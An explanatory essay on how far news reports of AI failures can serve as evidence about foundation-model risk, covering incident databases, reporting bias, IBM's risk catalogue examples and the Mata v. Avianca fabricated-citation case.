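# News reports of AI failures as evidence about the risks of foundation models

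## What a news report of an AI failure can and cannot show

News reports of AI failures describe events in which an AI system caused harm or allegedly did. For example, a lawyer files a brief that cites court decisions a chatbot invented, or a family sues a chatbot company after a relative's death. Companies, researchers and governments use such stories to explain the risks of AI, and public databases now hold thousands of them. A single story can support only some of the conclusions people draw, which range from "this kind of failure is possible" to "AI is becoming more dangerous".

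Many of the recent stories concern products, such as chatbots and image generators, built on foundation models, which are AI models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), wrote there that every model adapted from a foundation model inherits its defects. An isolated failure therefore deserves attention, because the same fault may be present in many other products. But the fault may instead lie in the instructions a company wrote for its product, in the documents it connected to the model, or in what a user did with the output, and a journalist outside the company can seldom tell which.

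### Incidents, hazards and risk

Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), found no consensus definition of an AI "incident" as of July 2025. Two definitions matter most for press evidence, because each determines what enters a large database built from news reports. Human editors compile the AI Incident Database (AIID), mainly from articles that contributors submit. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to pick out events from world news.

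The AIID's definition of an incident covers an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) count a system as implicated if the specific harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it. The system need not be the only or main cause. The definition includes the word "alleged" because the editors record what public sources claim and do not try to settle whether each claim is true.

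The OECD's wording is stricter on its face. As Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set it out, an AI incident is an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm of certain kinds:

- injury or harm to people's health, including their mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
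- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An event that could plausibly lead to such harm, but has not yet done so, is an AI hazard.

The AIID and the OECD classify near misses differently. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a voice-cloning scam in which a bank employee steps in as the victim is about to transfer money. The AIID counts this as an incident because only outside intervention prevented the loss, while under the OECD definition it is a hazard. The same news story therefore adds to the incident count in one database but not the other, although nobody disputes the facts.

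The two databases differ less in how they treat allegations in practice than their definitions suggest. The OECD definition requires that harm occurred, but the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* states that the OECD does not independently verify the accuracy of the news it collects. The monitor's software sorts articles by what they report, so an "incident" there is a harm that some news outlet described. Neither database presents an "incident" as an established finding.

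Risk differs in kind from an incident. Perset and Aranda treat risk as a function of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences, so an explosion at a chemical plant is a greater risk when many people live nearby. A press report can show a good deal about severity, at least for the people it describes, but almost nothing about probability, and this causes most of the problems with press examples.

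### Four claims and the evidence each needs

People use news reports of AI failures to support claims about whether a failure can happen, how often it happens, why it happened, and whether the risk is growing. One verified case proves only that the failure can happen.

A verified news report of an AI failure shows that the failure can happen. Verification means establishing that the event took place, that an AI system played the part ascribed to it, and that harm followed. A court order or a regulator's findings can establish this, but a newly filed lawsuit shows only that someone has made the allegation. Atherton and McGregor's rules for titles reflect this difference. They use "allegedly" for a pending claim, state a court's formal finding as fact, and treat the conduct behind a settlement without an admission as still alleged. Companies also replace the model behind a product while keeping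 the brand, so a failure proved for a 2022 system may no longer occur under the same name in 2026, and someone would have to test the current version to find out. Proof that a failure is possible matters a great deal when a developer had ruled it out, and little when everyone expected it. If the harm is grave enough, a single case can justify a safeguard before anyone knows how often the failure occurs.

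News reports cannot show how often a given AI harm happens. A harm rate is the number of harms divided by exposure, which is the number of occasions on which the harm could have occurred. Exposure can be measured in conversations, users or miles driven, and the choice of measure changes the rate. Calculating a rate requires an exposure figure and either a full count of harms or a representative sample, and news reports provide none of these. For most kinds of AI harm, data on deployment and use either do not exist or are not public, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026).

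Without knowing how often a model is used, readers can overestimate or underestimate its risk. Ten shocking stories may come out of billions of harmless conversations. But Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that a language model with millions of monthly users can harm thousands of people even if it has only a small probability of inventing facts, and the press will describe a handful of them. Counting database entries does not measure the amount of harm either, because some AIID entries cover hundreds of instances and others a single one. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 child-related incidents, cautions that it counts reported incidents rather than distinct failures, since a single product can generate many incidents.

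A news report can rarely show why an AI system failed, because finding the cause takes records that journalists rarely see. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists logs of how users interacted with the system and what it did, changes to its task or permissions, and the organisation's records of design changes after release, the safeguards in place and who approved what. Public databases mostly hold high-level information, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes, which is enough to sort cases by sector or type of harm but not to tell two similar failures apart. For example, Paeth and colleagues describe reports of accidents involving the same models of autonomous vehicle. The accidents may have had different causes, but the reports contain no technical detail to distinguish them.

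Analysts can still make informed guesses about technical causes. One classification scheme in the AIID marks each cause as "known" or "potential". MIT runs a tracker in which a language model reads the AIID's reports and suggests possible causes, and it warns users to treat the patterns as indicative and check them with further analysis. These suggestions are a reasonable place to start an investigation, but they add no evidence beyond what the original articles contain.

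**Whether it is growing.** "Growing" can mean that more people are harmed in total or that each use has become more dangerous, and one can rise while the other falls. Showing either requires figures from at least two periods, gathered in the same way, and some reason to think that the share of harms reaching the public record did not change. Showing that each use has become more dangerous also requires knowing how much the systems were used in each period.

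A raw count usually takes the place of all this. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, gives 362 AIID incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024. It calls these *reported* incidents and notes that the AIID's coverage leans towards English-language media and highly visible events. Others draw stronger conclusions from the same source. In TIME magazine, Booth (2026) wrote that the technology's "potential to cause harm has become clearer" and then cited the rising AIID counts. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) presents the AI Index figures under the heading "The Acceleration of Documented Harm" and reads them as a sign that deployment is outpacing safety assurance.

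That paper also says the counts are severe underestimates, which is very likely right but does not make the inference sound. The trend still holds if the record misses the same proportion of harms every year, but a change in that proportion can produce a trend in the counts even when the number of harms has not changed. A claim that deployment is outpacing assurance also needs a measure of deployment, which incident counts do not contain.

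### Six filters between a harm and a database entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass through before it enters the record. To see how a case can drop out, suppose a bank's credit-scoring model wrongly turns down applicants from certain postcodes.

1. **Detection.** The harm occurs and somebody is able to notice it. Each applicant sees a refusal, but nobody outside the bank sees the pattern.
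2. **Attribution.** Somebody recognises an AI failure behind the harm. An applicant may blame a clerk, or their own finances.
3. **Recording.** Somebody makes a record of the harm, and the record survives. A complaint by telephone may leave no trace.
4. **Disclosure and reporting.** The record reaches a person who reports it. A confidential settlement would end the matter here.
5. **Capture.** The database picks up the report. A story in a small local newspaper may escape both the AIID's contributors and the OECD's software.
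6. **Scope.** The report fits the database's definition. Atherton and McGregor give an example of a case that does not: a company's AI programme exposes employee data through ordinary access controls, with no AI component causing the leak.

A harm becomes an entry only if it passes all six filters, so the pass rates multiply. Nobody knows the true rates, but if each filter let through half of the cases that reached it, (1/2)⁶ = 1/64 of all harms would become entries, or about 16 in 1,000.

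Filters that let some kinds of harm through more often than others distort a database more than filters that are equally strict with all of them. If one kind of harm passes each of six filters 90% of the time and another passes each 30% of the time, about 53% of the first kind and 0.07% of the second reach the database. A threefold difference at each filter becomes a 729-fold difference at the end. This is selection bias, which occurs when some kinds of event are more likely than others to be recorded. Because of it, the mix of harms in a database can be very different from the mix in the world.

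Mengesha and colleagues expect a harm to be more likely to be recorded if it is acute, dramatic, novel and clearly caused by an AI system. It also helps if the harm affects consumers and the victims are identifiable, vocal individuals who speak English and have resources, or if the sector is regulated or the subject fashionable. Their examples are a chatbot in the United States whose shocking output goes viral and leads the company to issue a statement, and an autonomous vehicle in a fatal collision that a regulator investigates.

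Some harms have only a moderate chance of being reported because they may not be attributed to an AI system or disclosed, such as algorithmic bias that comes to light through litigation. Harms are unlikely to be reported when they are slow, subtle and spread across many people, often marginalised or remote, in a setting where no institution keeps records and those who know have reasons to stay quiet. An example is a credit-scoring model used in a country where English is not the main language. No single claimant can afford to pursue the case, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern.

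These profiles are reasoned judgements without percentages, but the AIID's editors describe the skew in similar terms, and researchers have measured parts of it in press coverage.

The funnel accounts only for harms that drop out, not for false, duplicated or exaggerated reports that get in. A wrong story can pass through the later filters as easily as a true one. Mengesha and colleagues nonetheless regard database counts as a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, because so much goes unreported. This argument is persuasive for slow, diffuse harms but weaker for rare, spectacular ones, where the press reports most real cases and a few mistaken or repeated entries could outnumber the cases it misses.

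### What a count is made of

The chance that a harm makes it through the whole funnel is its reporting probability. With that term in hand, the ingredients of a raw count fit into one line:

**recorded count = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability**

Mengesha and colleagues name the same three factors to explain why raw counts are misleading: how widely people use a system, how often harm occurs per use, and how readily people notice incidents. An invented example shows what can happen when all three change at once.

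| Invented figures | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses (exposure) | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | × 3 |
| Harm rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | × ½ |
| Harms | 100 | 150 | × 1.5 |
| Reporting probability | 10% | 20% | × 2 |
| Reports | 10 | 30 | × 3 |

Reports have tripled while each use has become half as dangerous. A headline about a threefold surge would be accurate about the reports but wrong about the product's safety. Yet the maker could not simply claim success, because 50 more people were harmed in the second year than in the first. Mengesha and colleagues call this combination of rising exposure and falling harm per use "Mitigating" and warn that total harm can still be large and growing.

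A reader of the news sees only the bottom row. The same rise from 10 reports to 30 would appear if uses stayed at 1,000,000, reporting stayed at 10% and the harm rate tripled to 3 in 10,000. In that case, the product would be three times as dangerous and 300 people would come to harm in year two. A reader cannot distinguish this case from the one in the table by counting reports more carefully, and would need outside information on at least two of the three factors.

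Report counts can also be falsely reassuring. In a third year, invented like the others in the table, uses double to 6,000,000, the harm rate stays at 1 in 20,000, and the reporting probability drops to 5% because editors tire of the subject. Harms double to 300, but reports fall from 30 to 15.

Such swings in attention are plausible. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, describes two opposing effects on the number of reports in the AIID. Public excitement about AI brings in more reports while usage grows, so reports and usage appear connected even where harm has not changed. As AI becomes routine, each new incident attracts less coverage. The paper suggests that underreporting is by far the stronger effect, but presents this only as a suspicion.

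The AIID's count rose by about 55% between 2024 and 2025, but the formula can't show whether harm per use rose or fell without figures for the use of AI systems and the reporting probability. With a steady reporting probability, harm per use would have fallen if use grew by more than 55% and risen if it grew by less. The OECD's monitor also shows a steep increase, with a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026, and the AI Index notes that the two databases agree. That agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both draw on overlapping news sources and a surge of press interest would raise both counts.

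News reports can still show trends in harm if the probability that a harm is reported stays the same. However low that probability is, it cancels out when two years are compared, so the growth in reports equals the growth in harms. Dividing by the growth in exposure then gives the change in the harm rate. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they compare periods instead of estimating absolute levels, and they estimate exposure and harm separately where public data permit. The assumption of stable reporting is easier to defend over a short span and for a narrow type of harm than for "AI incidents" as a whole.

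### When there are no reports

A system may have no recorded incidents because nobody used it, because it caused no harm, or because it caused plenty of harm that had almost no chance of being reported. Mengesha and colleagues list treating missing data as absence of harm as one of four basic problems with raw counts. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that a lack of records is not evidence that a sector or country has had no incidents.

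The absence of reports is stronger evidence that no harm occurred when any harm would probably have been reported. If 100 harms have occurred and each independently has a 1% chance of being reported, the probability that none is reported is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so having no reports would be unsurprising. If the chance is 10%, that probability drops to about 3 in 100,000. A year without reports of fatal robotaxi crashes in an American city is therefore fairly good evidence that there were none, since police, regulators and reporters would all notice one. But if no one reports in a year that chatbots are deepening their users' dependence on them, that is hardly evidence that it isn't happening. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* argues that, in children, dependency and subtle persuasion build up slowly and rarely produce a single event that anyone could report.

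The same caution applies to comparisons between companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents and corporate disclosures, notes that databases that draw on media reports overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. A small developer with no reported incidents may have a safer product, fewer users, or no journalists covering it.

Companies' own monitoring catches only some failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Some harms with diffuse effects may never appear in a provider's logs, in which case they come to light only if the people affected recognise what happened and tell someone.

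For harms that are too private or too widespread for case-by-case reporting, Mengesha and colleagues recommend instead using surveys of how common the harm is and data from the companies that run the systems. If the plausible range still spans more than a factor of a hundred even with these sources, their method requires the analyst to abstain and record that the evidence cannot support an estimate.

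## IBM's risk catalogue and its press examples

IBM publishes a catalogue of foundation model risks and illustrates many entries with news stories. The catalogue began as *Foundation models* (2024), a white paper by IBM's AI Ethics Board that lists 49 risks and gives 30 examples covering 28 of them. IBM researchers later developed the list into the AI Risk Atlas, an online reference with a page for each risk. IBM also sells software for governing AI, which the white paper describes among the remedies.

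The catalogue pairs each news story with a definition of the risk it illustrates. This makes it unusually easy to check whether the event was a case of that risk and whether later developments change that assessment.

### How IBM builds an entry

Each entry in the white paper has a short definition, a paragraph on why the risk is a concern, and a label. The label marks the risk as "traditional" if it comes from earlier forms of AI, "amplified" if it existed before but foundation models intensify it, or "new" if it arises from the models' ability to generate content. IBM also groups the risks by whether they come from a model's inputs, its outputs, or wider problems of law, governance and society. The press examples follow in separate tables.

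The Atlas describes each risk on a single page. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin et al., 2025) shows the page for hallucination, which IBM defines as output that is inaccurate or untruthful with respect to the model's training data or input. According to the page, such output can mislead users and end up in later documents. The page also includes a public example, which IBM provides "when available", and references to the matching entries in two other risk lists. In the white paper, the example for hallucination is the American lawyer who filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented.

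The entries give no probability or measure of severity for any risk. The paragraphs on why a risk matters rely on "might" and "could", and many repeat the same warning about fines, reputational harm and disruption to operations. The label "amplified" makes a stronger claim, that foundation models made a risk worse. Supporting that claim requires a comparison with earlier systems, which few of the examples offer. The closest is an FBI warning that advances in AI had made sexual deepfakes higher in quality, easier to customise and more accessible.

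In a notice above the examples, IBM says that many of the events "are still evolving or have been resolved" and that the examples are "for illustrative purposes only". This is a fair disclaimer, and IBM does not pass off the news stories as proof. But the notice doesn't identify which events are unresolved or how the others ended, so a reader cannot tell an established case from a failed one. The Atlas repeats the notice on each page, even on *Harmful output risk for AI*, which has no example.

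### Thirty examples, nine events

Fewer than a third of the white paper's examples describe an event where an AI product failed or someone was harmed.

| Kind of example | Number | What the examples describe |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 9 | Samsung's code leak; ChatGPT's data exposure; invented court citations; hostile replies from Bing's chatbot; a Belgian man's death; sexualised avatars from the Lensa app; robocalls imitating the US president; undisclosed AI replies on an emotional support service; low pay for data labellers |
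| Research finding | 7 | Bias in healthcare data; models degrading when trained on AI output; deletion rights; bypassed safeguards; errors in gender classification; insecure code; race prediction from medical images |
| Lawsuit | 4 | New York Times v. OpenAI; J.L. v. Alphabet (twice); the GitHub Copilot suit |
| Commentary | 4 | Limits on moving data abroad; health details typed into chatbots; threats to elections; actors' fears for their jobs |
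| Decision by an institution | 3 | Journals refusing ChatGPT as an author; refusals of copyright and of patents for AI-generated work |
| Company document | 2 | OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (twice) |
| Official warning | 1 | The FBI on deepfakes |

Some of these examples could be classified differently. The robocalls count as an event here, although IBM's text begins with the regulator's decision to outlaw them. Seven of the 30 examples cite no press article, only research papers, a think tank, the FBI or OpenAI.

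A research study can measure an error rate, which a news event cannot. The white paper cites Gender Shades, a 2018 study that found error rates of up to 35% for darker-skinned women in commercial software that guesses a person's gender. The study is much stronger evidence about frequency than any of the nine events, but it concerns older, single-purpose systems. It also only loosely fits its entry, "decision bias", because IBM's main table defines that as unfairness in decisions that people make using a model's output, and the study measured the software's own mistakes.

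Commentary is the weakest kind of example. The entry on disinformation mentions robocalls that give voters the wrong date, a faked recording of a candidate confessing to a crime, and invented local news reports. This is a composite report, which describes a pattern or many cases at once instead of a single event. It may be sensible as a warning, but IBM names no candidate, election or date, so readers cannot verify whether any of these things had happened.

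Twenty-one risks have no example, including data poisoning (planting corrupt training data), the re-identification of people in anonymised data, dangerous advice, plagiarism and environmental damage. The lack of an example does not mean that a risk is more theoretical than the others. "Copyright infringement", which covers output that is too close to protected work, has none, even though the programmers who sued over GitHub Copilot allege exactly that and IBM cites their case under another risk.

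### The ChatGPT data exposure

In March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw titles from other people's chat histories, and some subscribers' payment details were visible to strangers. IBM uses this to illustrate the risk of "exposing personal information", which it defines as a model's output revealing personal data from its training material or a prompt.

OpenAI's account of the outage instead describes a fault in how ChatGPT's servers retrieved user information. The servers kept this information in Redis, a fast temporary store, and fetched it through a pool of shared connections using an open-source library called redis-py. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stayed in the connection. The next request on that connection, possibly made for a different user, could then pick it up. This usually caused an error, but occasionally the leftover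 data was of the expected type and the server accepted it as valid. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI introduced a change that sharply increased the number of cancelled requests, and these previously improbable mix-ups began to occur.

The language model played no part in this. The payment details appeared on an account page and in confirmation emails sent to the wrong people, not in a conversation where the model repeated a card number it had memorised. A bank or an online shop with the same bug could have exposed its customers in the same way. OpenAI has an interest in how the public sees the episode, but there is little reason to doubt its account of the cause. Its explanation is specific, the fault was in a public software library where outsiders could look for it, and the company admits that its own server change triggered the problem.

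IBM's summary also omits OpenAI's qualifications about the scale of the exposure. It says the payment information of 1.2% of ChatGPT Plus subscribers was exposed. OpenAI said this information may have been visible for 1.2% of the subscribers who were active during a particular nine-hour window, and it believed the number whose data another person actually saw was "extremely low". OpenAI gave no subscriber total, so nobody can convert the percentage into a number of people.

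The example is therefore not evidence for the risk as IBM defines it. The risk may still be real, but it needs different evidence, such as tests that draw personal data out of a model. The episode supports a more ordinary warning that a chatbot provider stores sensitive information, which the software around the model can leak. The episode would be hard to count as an AI incident under the AIID's rule on leaks that no AI component caused.

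More than two years later, IBM's *Exposing personal information risk for AI*, updated in June 2025, still repeats the example almost word for word. IBM had meanwhile reconsidered the entry, changing the risk's label from "new" to "amplified", but had not reconsidered the story.

### The Samsung code leak

The Samsung example fits its risk much better. IBM calls the risk "confidential data in prompt", and the example is an employee who accidentally leaked source code to ChatGPT.

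The story came from the Economist Korea. *Concerns turned into reality* (Dissent, 2023), a post on DataBreaches.Net, gives a machine translation of the article. According to the article, the leaks began within 20 days of Samsung's semiconductor division allowing staff to use ChatGPT. CIO Dive describes three cases from the same report. One employee pasted in faulty code from a program connected with a database of factory measurements and asked for a solution. Another wanted to optimise code for identifying defective equipment. The third converted a meeting recording to text and had ChatGPT write the minutes.

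Samsung did not respond to CIO Dive's request for comment, but it limited each prompt to 1,024 bytes and later banned chatbots, a measure it told Fortune (2023) was temporary. The details of the three cases come from one newspaper's reporting, but Samsung's actions strongly suggest that something happened.

The example supports the claim that employees will give a chatbot company secrets, and it suggests that they do so to get ordinary work done faster. It does not support the other half of IBM's entry, which warns that a model might expose confidential information in its output, because none of these accounts describes ChatGPT repeating Samsung's code to anyone. "Leak" here means that the data reached OpenAI's servers, beyond Samsung's control.

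Retellings differ on how certain it is that ChatGPT retained the data Samsung employees entered. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 768* records that ChatGPT "allegedly retained" the data, leading to a "purported" breach of confidentiality. The OECD's incident monitor uses AI-generated summaries, and its entry *Samsung Employees Leak Sensitive Data to ChatGPT, Raising AI Confidentiality Concerns* (2023) states as fact that the system stored the data for training. The monitor lists the same leak again in *Samsung Data Leak Caused by Employee Use of Generative AI Tools* (2026), which is dated June 2026 even though its own summary places the events in 2023. Anyone who counted incidents by entry date would therefore wrongly include a Samsung leak in 2026.

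### Three lawsuits that were open in 2024

When IBM published the white paper, courts had not decided any of the three lawsuits it cites. Even an unproven complaint is some evidence of a legal risk, because defending a case costs money whoever wins.

**New York Times v. OpenAI.** IBM uses this suit to illustrate "data usage rights", the risk that copyright, licences or terms of service restrict the data a developer can use to build a model. The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training chatbots on its articles without permission. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts that the case was grouped with similar suits before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide without a trial whether such training is "fair use", the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent.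 In November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders.

The outsiders disagree, and not only along industry lines. Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports that the US government told the court that training on copyrighted texts shouldn't expose developers to broad liability. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which supports neither side, thinks the training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably is not. Stein had not ruled by mid-November 2026.

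The case therefore does not change the risk that training infringes copyright. But IBM's entry claims only that the law is unsettled and that companies might face legal consequences, and nearly three years of litigation support that claim better than the complaint alone did. A victory for OpenAI would weaken the copyright part of the risk in the United States, but it would not remove the risks from terms of service or other countries' laws, which IBM's definition also covers.

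The case has also produced a count of failures together with a measure of use, which press reports almost never contain. In an October 2026 brief, described in PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI stated that its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats. That is 1.2 per million, or about 1,200 per billion if the rate held generally. OpenAI is a party to the case, and the number depends on how its expert chose the chats and how much copied text counted as verbatim. The figure bears on IBM's "copyright infringement" entry, which has no example, rather than on the risk IBM attached to the suit.

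Knowing Machines' *J.L. v. Alphabet* describes a proposed class action, led by an anonymous bestselling author, over content that people had posted on social media and on Google's platforms. The suit illustrates the privacy risk of having personal information in training data. It also illustrates the difficulty of honouring people's rights over their data, because the plaintiffs alleged that Google's Bard chatbot had no way to "unlearn" what it had absorbed.

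A judge dismissed the amended complaint in June 2024 "for now", as Konnath's *Google Gets Tweaked AI Data-Scraping Complaint Axed* (2024) put it. The order, quoted by the AI litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), relied on another judge's concerns about a similar complaint against OpenAI and gave the plaintiffs 21 days to try again. The court also combined the suit with one by visual artists. In September 2025 Judge Eumi K. Lee dismissed every claim against Alphabet, Google's parent company, along with claims about ten AI models that the plaintiffs had not connected to their own works. Some infringement claims survived, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). The case was still going in October 2026, when both sides opposed seven textbook authors' attempt to join it, according to PayAuthors' *Both Google and the authors'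 and artists' lead counsel oppose textbook authors' bid* (2026).

These rulings do not settle whether Google trained Bard on private information or whether such information can be removed from a trained model, so they do not count against either of IBM's risks. But the suit is now a copyright dispute, which makes it a poor example of both. Citing it twice also makes one set of unproven allegations look like two pieces of evidence. In January 2025, about seven months after the dismissal, IBM's Atlas page on personal information in training data still described the accusation against Google and Alphabet without mentioning any ruling.

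The white paper has a stronger example for the second risk, one that doesn't depend on a court's decision. Researchers at CSIRO's Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, pointed out that people can find out whether a language model used their data only by inspecting the training set or prompting the model. But developers often keep training sets secret, and safeguards may block the prompts.

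In 2022, programmers sued over GitHub Copilot, a code-writing tool from GitHub and OpenAI. They alleged that it reproduces their open-source code without the author's name and licence terms that must accompany any copy. IBM cites the case as an example of "source attribution", the risk that a model outputs its training data without indicating where it came from. This may put the company using the model at legal risk.

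In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against the programmers on their claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Writing for the court in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Miller (2026) accepted that the programmers could sue because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. But the statute forbids people to "remove or alter" copyright information from a copy of an existing work, and by the programmers' own description, Copilot creates new works that never contained that information. The court refused to consider a second theory, about the copying of code for training, because the programmers had forfeited it. The appeal did not include two claims for breach of contract.

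The decision weakens the legal part of IBM's risk. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, welcomed the ruling, and Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, called it a big win for programmers and internet users. The decision doesn't affect the technical part of the risk. At this stage a court takes the plaintiffs' factual allegations as given, so nobody has established how often Copilot copies code, or whether the programmers are right that copying is "only increasing as the model scales". A company that relied on IBM's example in 2024 now has somewhat less reason to worry about this statute, but it should still be as concerned as before about whose code it is shipping.

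A date and a line on the latest ruling would have kept all three examples honest at very little cost.

### The case for using examples anyway

Bagehorn and colleagues describe the Atlas as a "conversation starting point" with companies that are thinking of deploying AI. Many of the news stories work for that purpose, and IBM does not offer them as measurements. The catalogue gives lawyers, managers and engineers a common set of terms. They can decide which risks apply to their project and plan a technical safeguard or human oversight for each. They can also record the risks they considered and found not to apply.

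Examples help at the first step, which is getting people to ask whether the same thing could happen in their company. "Confidential data in prompt" means little to somebody who has never thought about where a prompt goes, but anyone who has worked in an office can picture an engineer pasting broken code into a chatbot. The story need not be typical to prompt that question. Bagehorn and colleagues do not test whether companies that read the examples make better decisions, but a list of bare definitions would probably work less well.

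The defence fails when an example illustrates the wrong cause, because people choose safeguards to fit the cause. After the March 2023 exposure, OpenAI fixed the bug and added checks that cached data belonged to the user requesting it. Preventing a model from revealing personal data would take other measures, such as removing that data before training or screening the model's answers. A manager who learned about the risk from IBM's example could order checks like OpenAI's and believe that they would stop a model from revealing personal data.

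### Starting from the intended use

*Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025), by Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues in another group at IBM, starts instead with what a company wants to do with a model. Catalogues list risks and benchmarks test models for them, but a company can't learn from either which risks matter for its project. Hallucination may be very important when a model summarises search results and irrelevant when it helps a novelist brainstorm. An older AI model usually did one job, so examining the model also meant examining its use. A foundation model can do thousands of jobs, so examining the model is no longer the same as examining a particular use.

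The framework therefore considers several parts of a system separately: the general field, the specific problem, the circumstances of deployment, the training data, the model and the prompt. Each can introduce its own risks. A company that has assessed a model can reuse that assessment in a new project, but it has to assess the new use and its circumstances.

To test the idea, Piorkowski and colleagues took five risks from the Atlas, including hallucination, toxic output and prompt injection (writing an input designed to make a model misbehave). They asked a panel of five AI risk researchers, one of them a co-author, under what conditions each risk should raise concern. The panel came up with fourteen conditions, one of which was that a malicious user who can prompt the model may force it to produce unexpected output. The team turned the conditions into questions and divided them among three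 questionnaires, one each for when a company defines the use, acquires a model and builds the system. The person planning the project answers the first, and data scientists answer the other two.

Their worked example is a chatbot that answers questions at a tourist attraction's visitor centre. The project owner describes the problem and the expected users, then answers whether people will supply the input, can see the output and might be malicious. For a public chatbot all three answers are yes, so prompt injection goes on the list of potential risks. Later, a data scientist checks whether the model's developer screened the training data for toxic content. If the documentation does not mention screening and there are no benchmark results, the researchers would still flag toxic output, because there is no evidence that the risk is absent. They leave the final decision to each organisation.

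This approach handles missing information better than a catalogue of news stories does, because it can list a risk that the press has never reported. However, it produces a list of potential risks that people must then review, and the researchers treat ranking them as outside the scope of their work. They cover only five risks and do not report a trial in a working company. They also exclude effects on jobs, communities and the environment, because these do not correspond neatly to a part of the system.

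Press examples are still useful in such a process. The framework requires that people who know little about AI risk can understand the questions, and Piorkowski and colleagues point to a United Nations questionnaire for police forces that includes examples of how risks may appear in practice. The Samsung story could similarly illustrate a question about what staff will type into a system and where the provider stores it. For an internal coding assistant, the company might halt the project because of the answer until it had negotiated different terms with its supplier. The story would hardly matter for the visitor centre's chatbot, which mostly answers tourists' questions about the attraction.

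## Fabricated court citations

The lawyer in IBM's example of hallucination was Steven Schwartz, who represented an injured passenger, Roberto Mata, against the airline Avianca. Mata said a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the suit, arguing that Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Schwartz wanted to reply that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the deadline. The judge, Castel (2023), later described in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* how that reply came to cite court decisions that did not exist.

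Schwartz's firm had limited access to federal cases through its research service. He had never used ChatGPT before and thought it was a "super search engine". He first told it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the deadline, and it gave a general answer that cited no cases. When he asked for supporting case law, "specific holdings in federal cases" and more cases, ChatGPT generated summaries and excerpts of invented decisions.

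Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief, without reading any of the decisions it cited. Two weeks after the filing, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven of them. Castel could not find several of the cases either, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. The two lawyers submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had also written.

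The excerpts resembled judicial opinions only superficially. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* began as a suit over one man's death but became another man's complaint that the airline had not let him board. Its docket number belonged to a different case, and the clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided it confirmed it was not authentic. *Petersen v. Iran Air* cited itself as precedent. The lawyers eventually admitted that ChatGPT had made up six decisions.

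In June 2023 Castel ordered the lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to Mata and each judge falsely named as the author of an opinion ChatGPT had made up. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool. He imposed the penalty because he found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith. They had stood by the cases after Avianca and the court questioned them, and Schwartz had not disclosed that he had looked for *Varghese* and failed to find it.

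### Why the evidence is strong

A fabricated citation is much easier to verify than most AI failures in the news. The false text is in a public filing, the opposing side gains by exposing it, and the judge who rules on it can question the lawyers under oath. In *Mata*, Schwartz also gave the court his prompts and ChatGPT's answers. The record therefore shows how the failure happened, which press reports rarely do. ChatGPT made up the cases, and neither lawyer confirmed that they existed before filing.

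Checking whether a decision exists takes little time. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the Free Law Project, an American non-profit, that match citations against more than 18 million on record. But someone has to read a real case carefully to discover that it does not support the point a lawyer cites it for. Opponents and judges probably miss more of these errors than they miss invented decisions.

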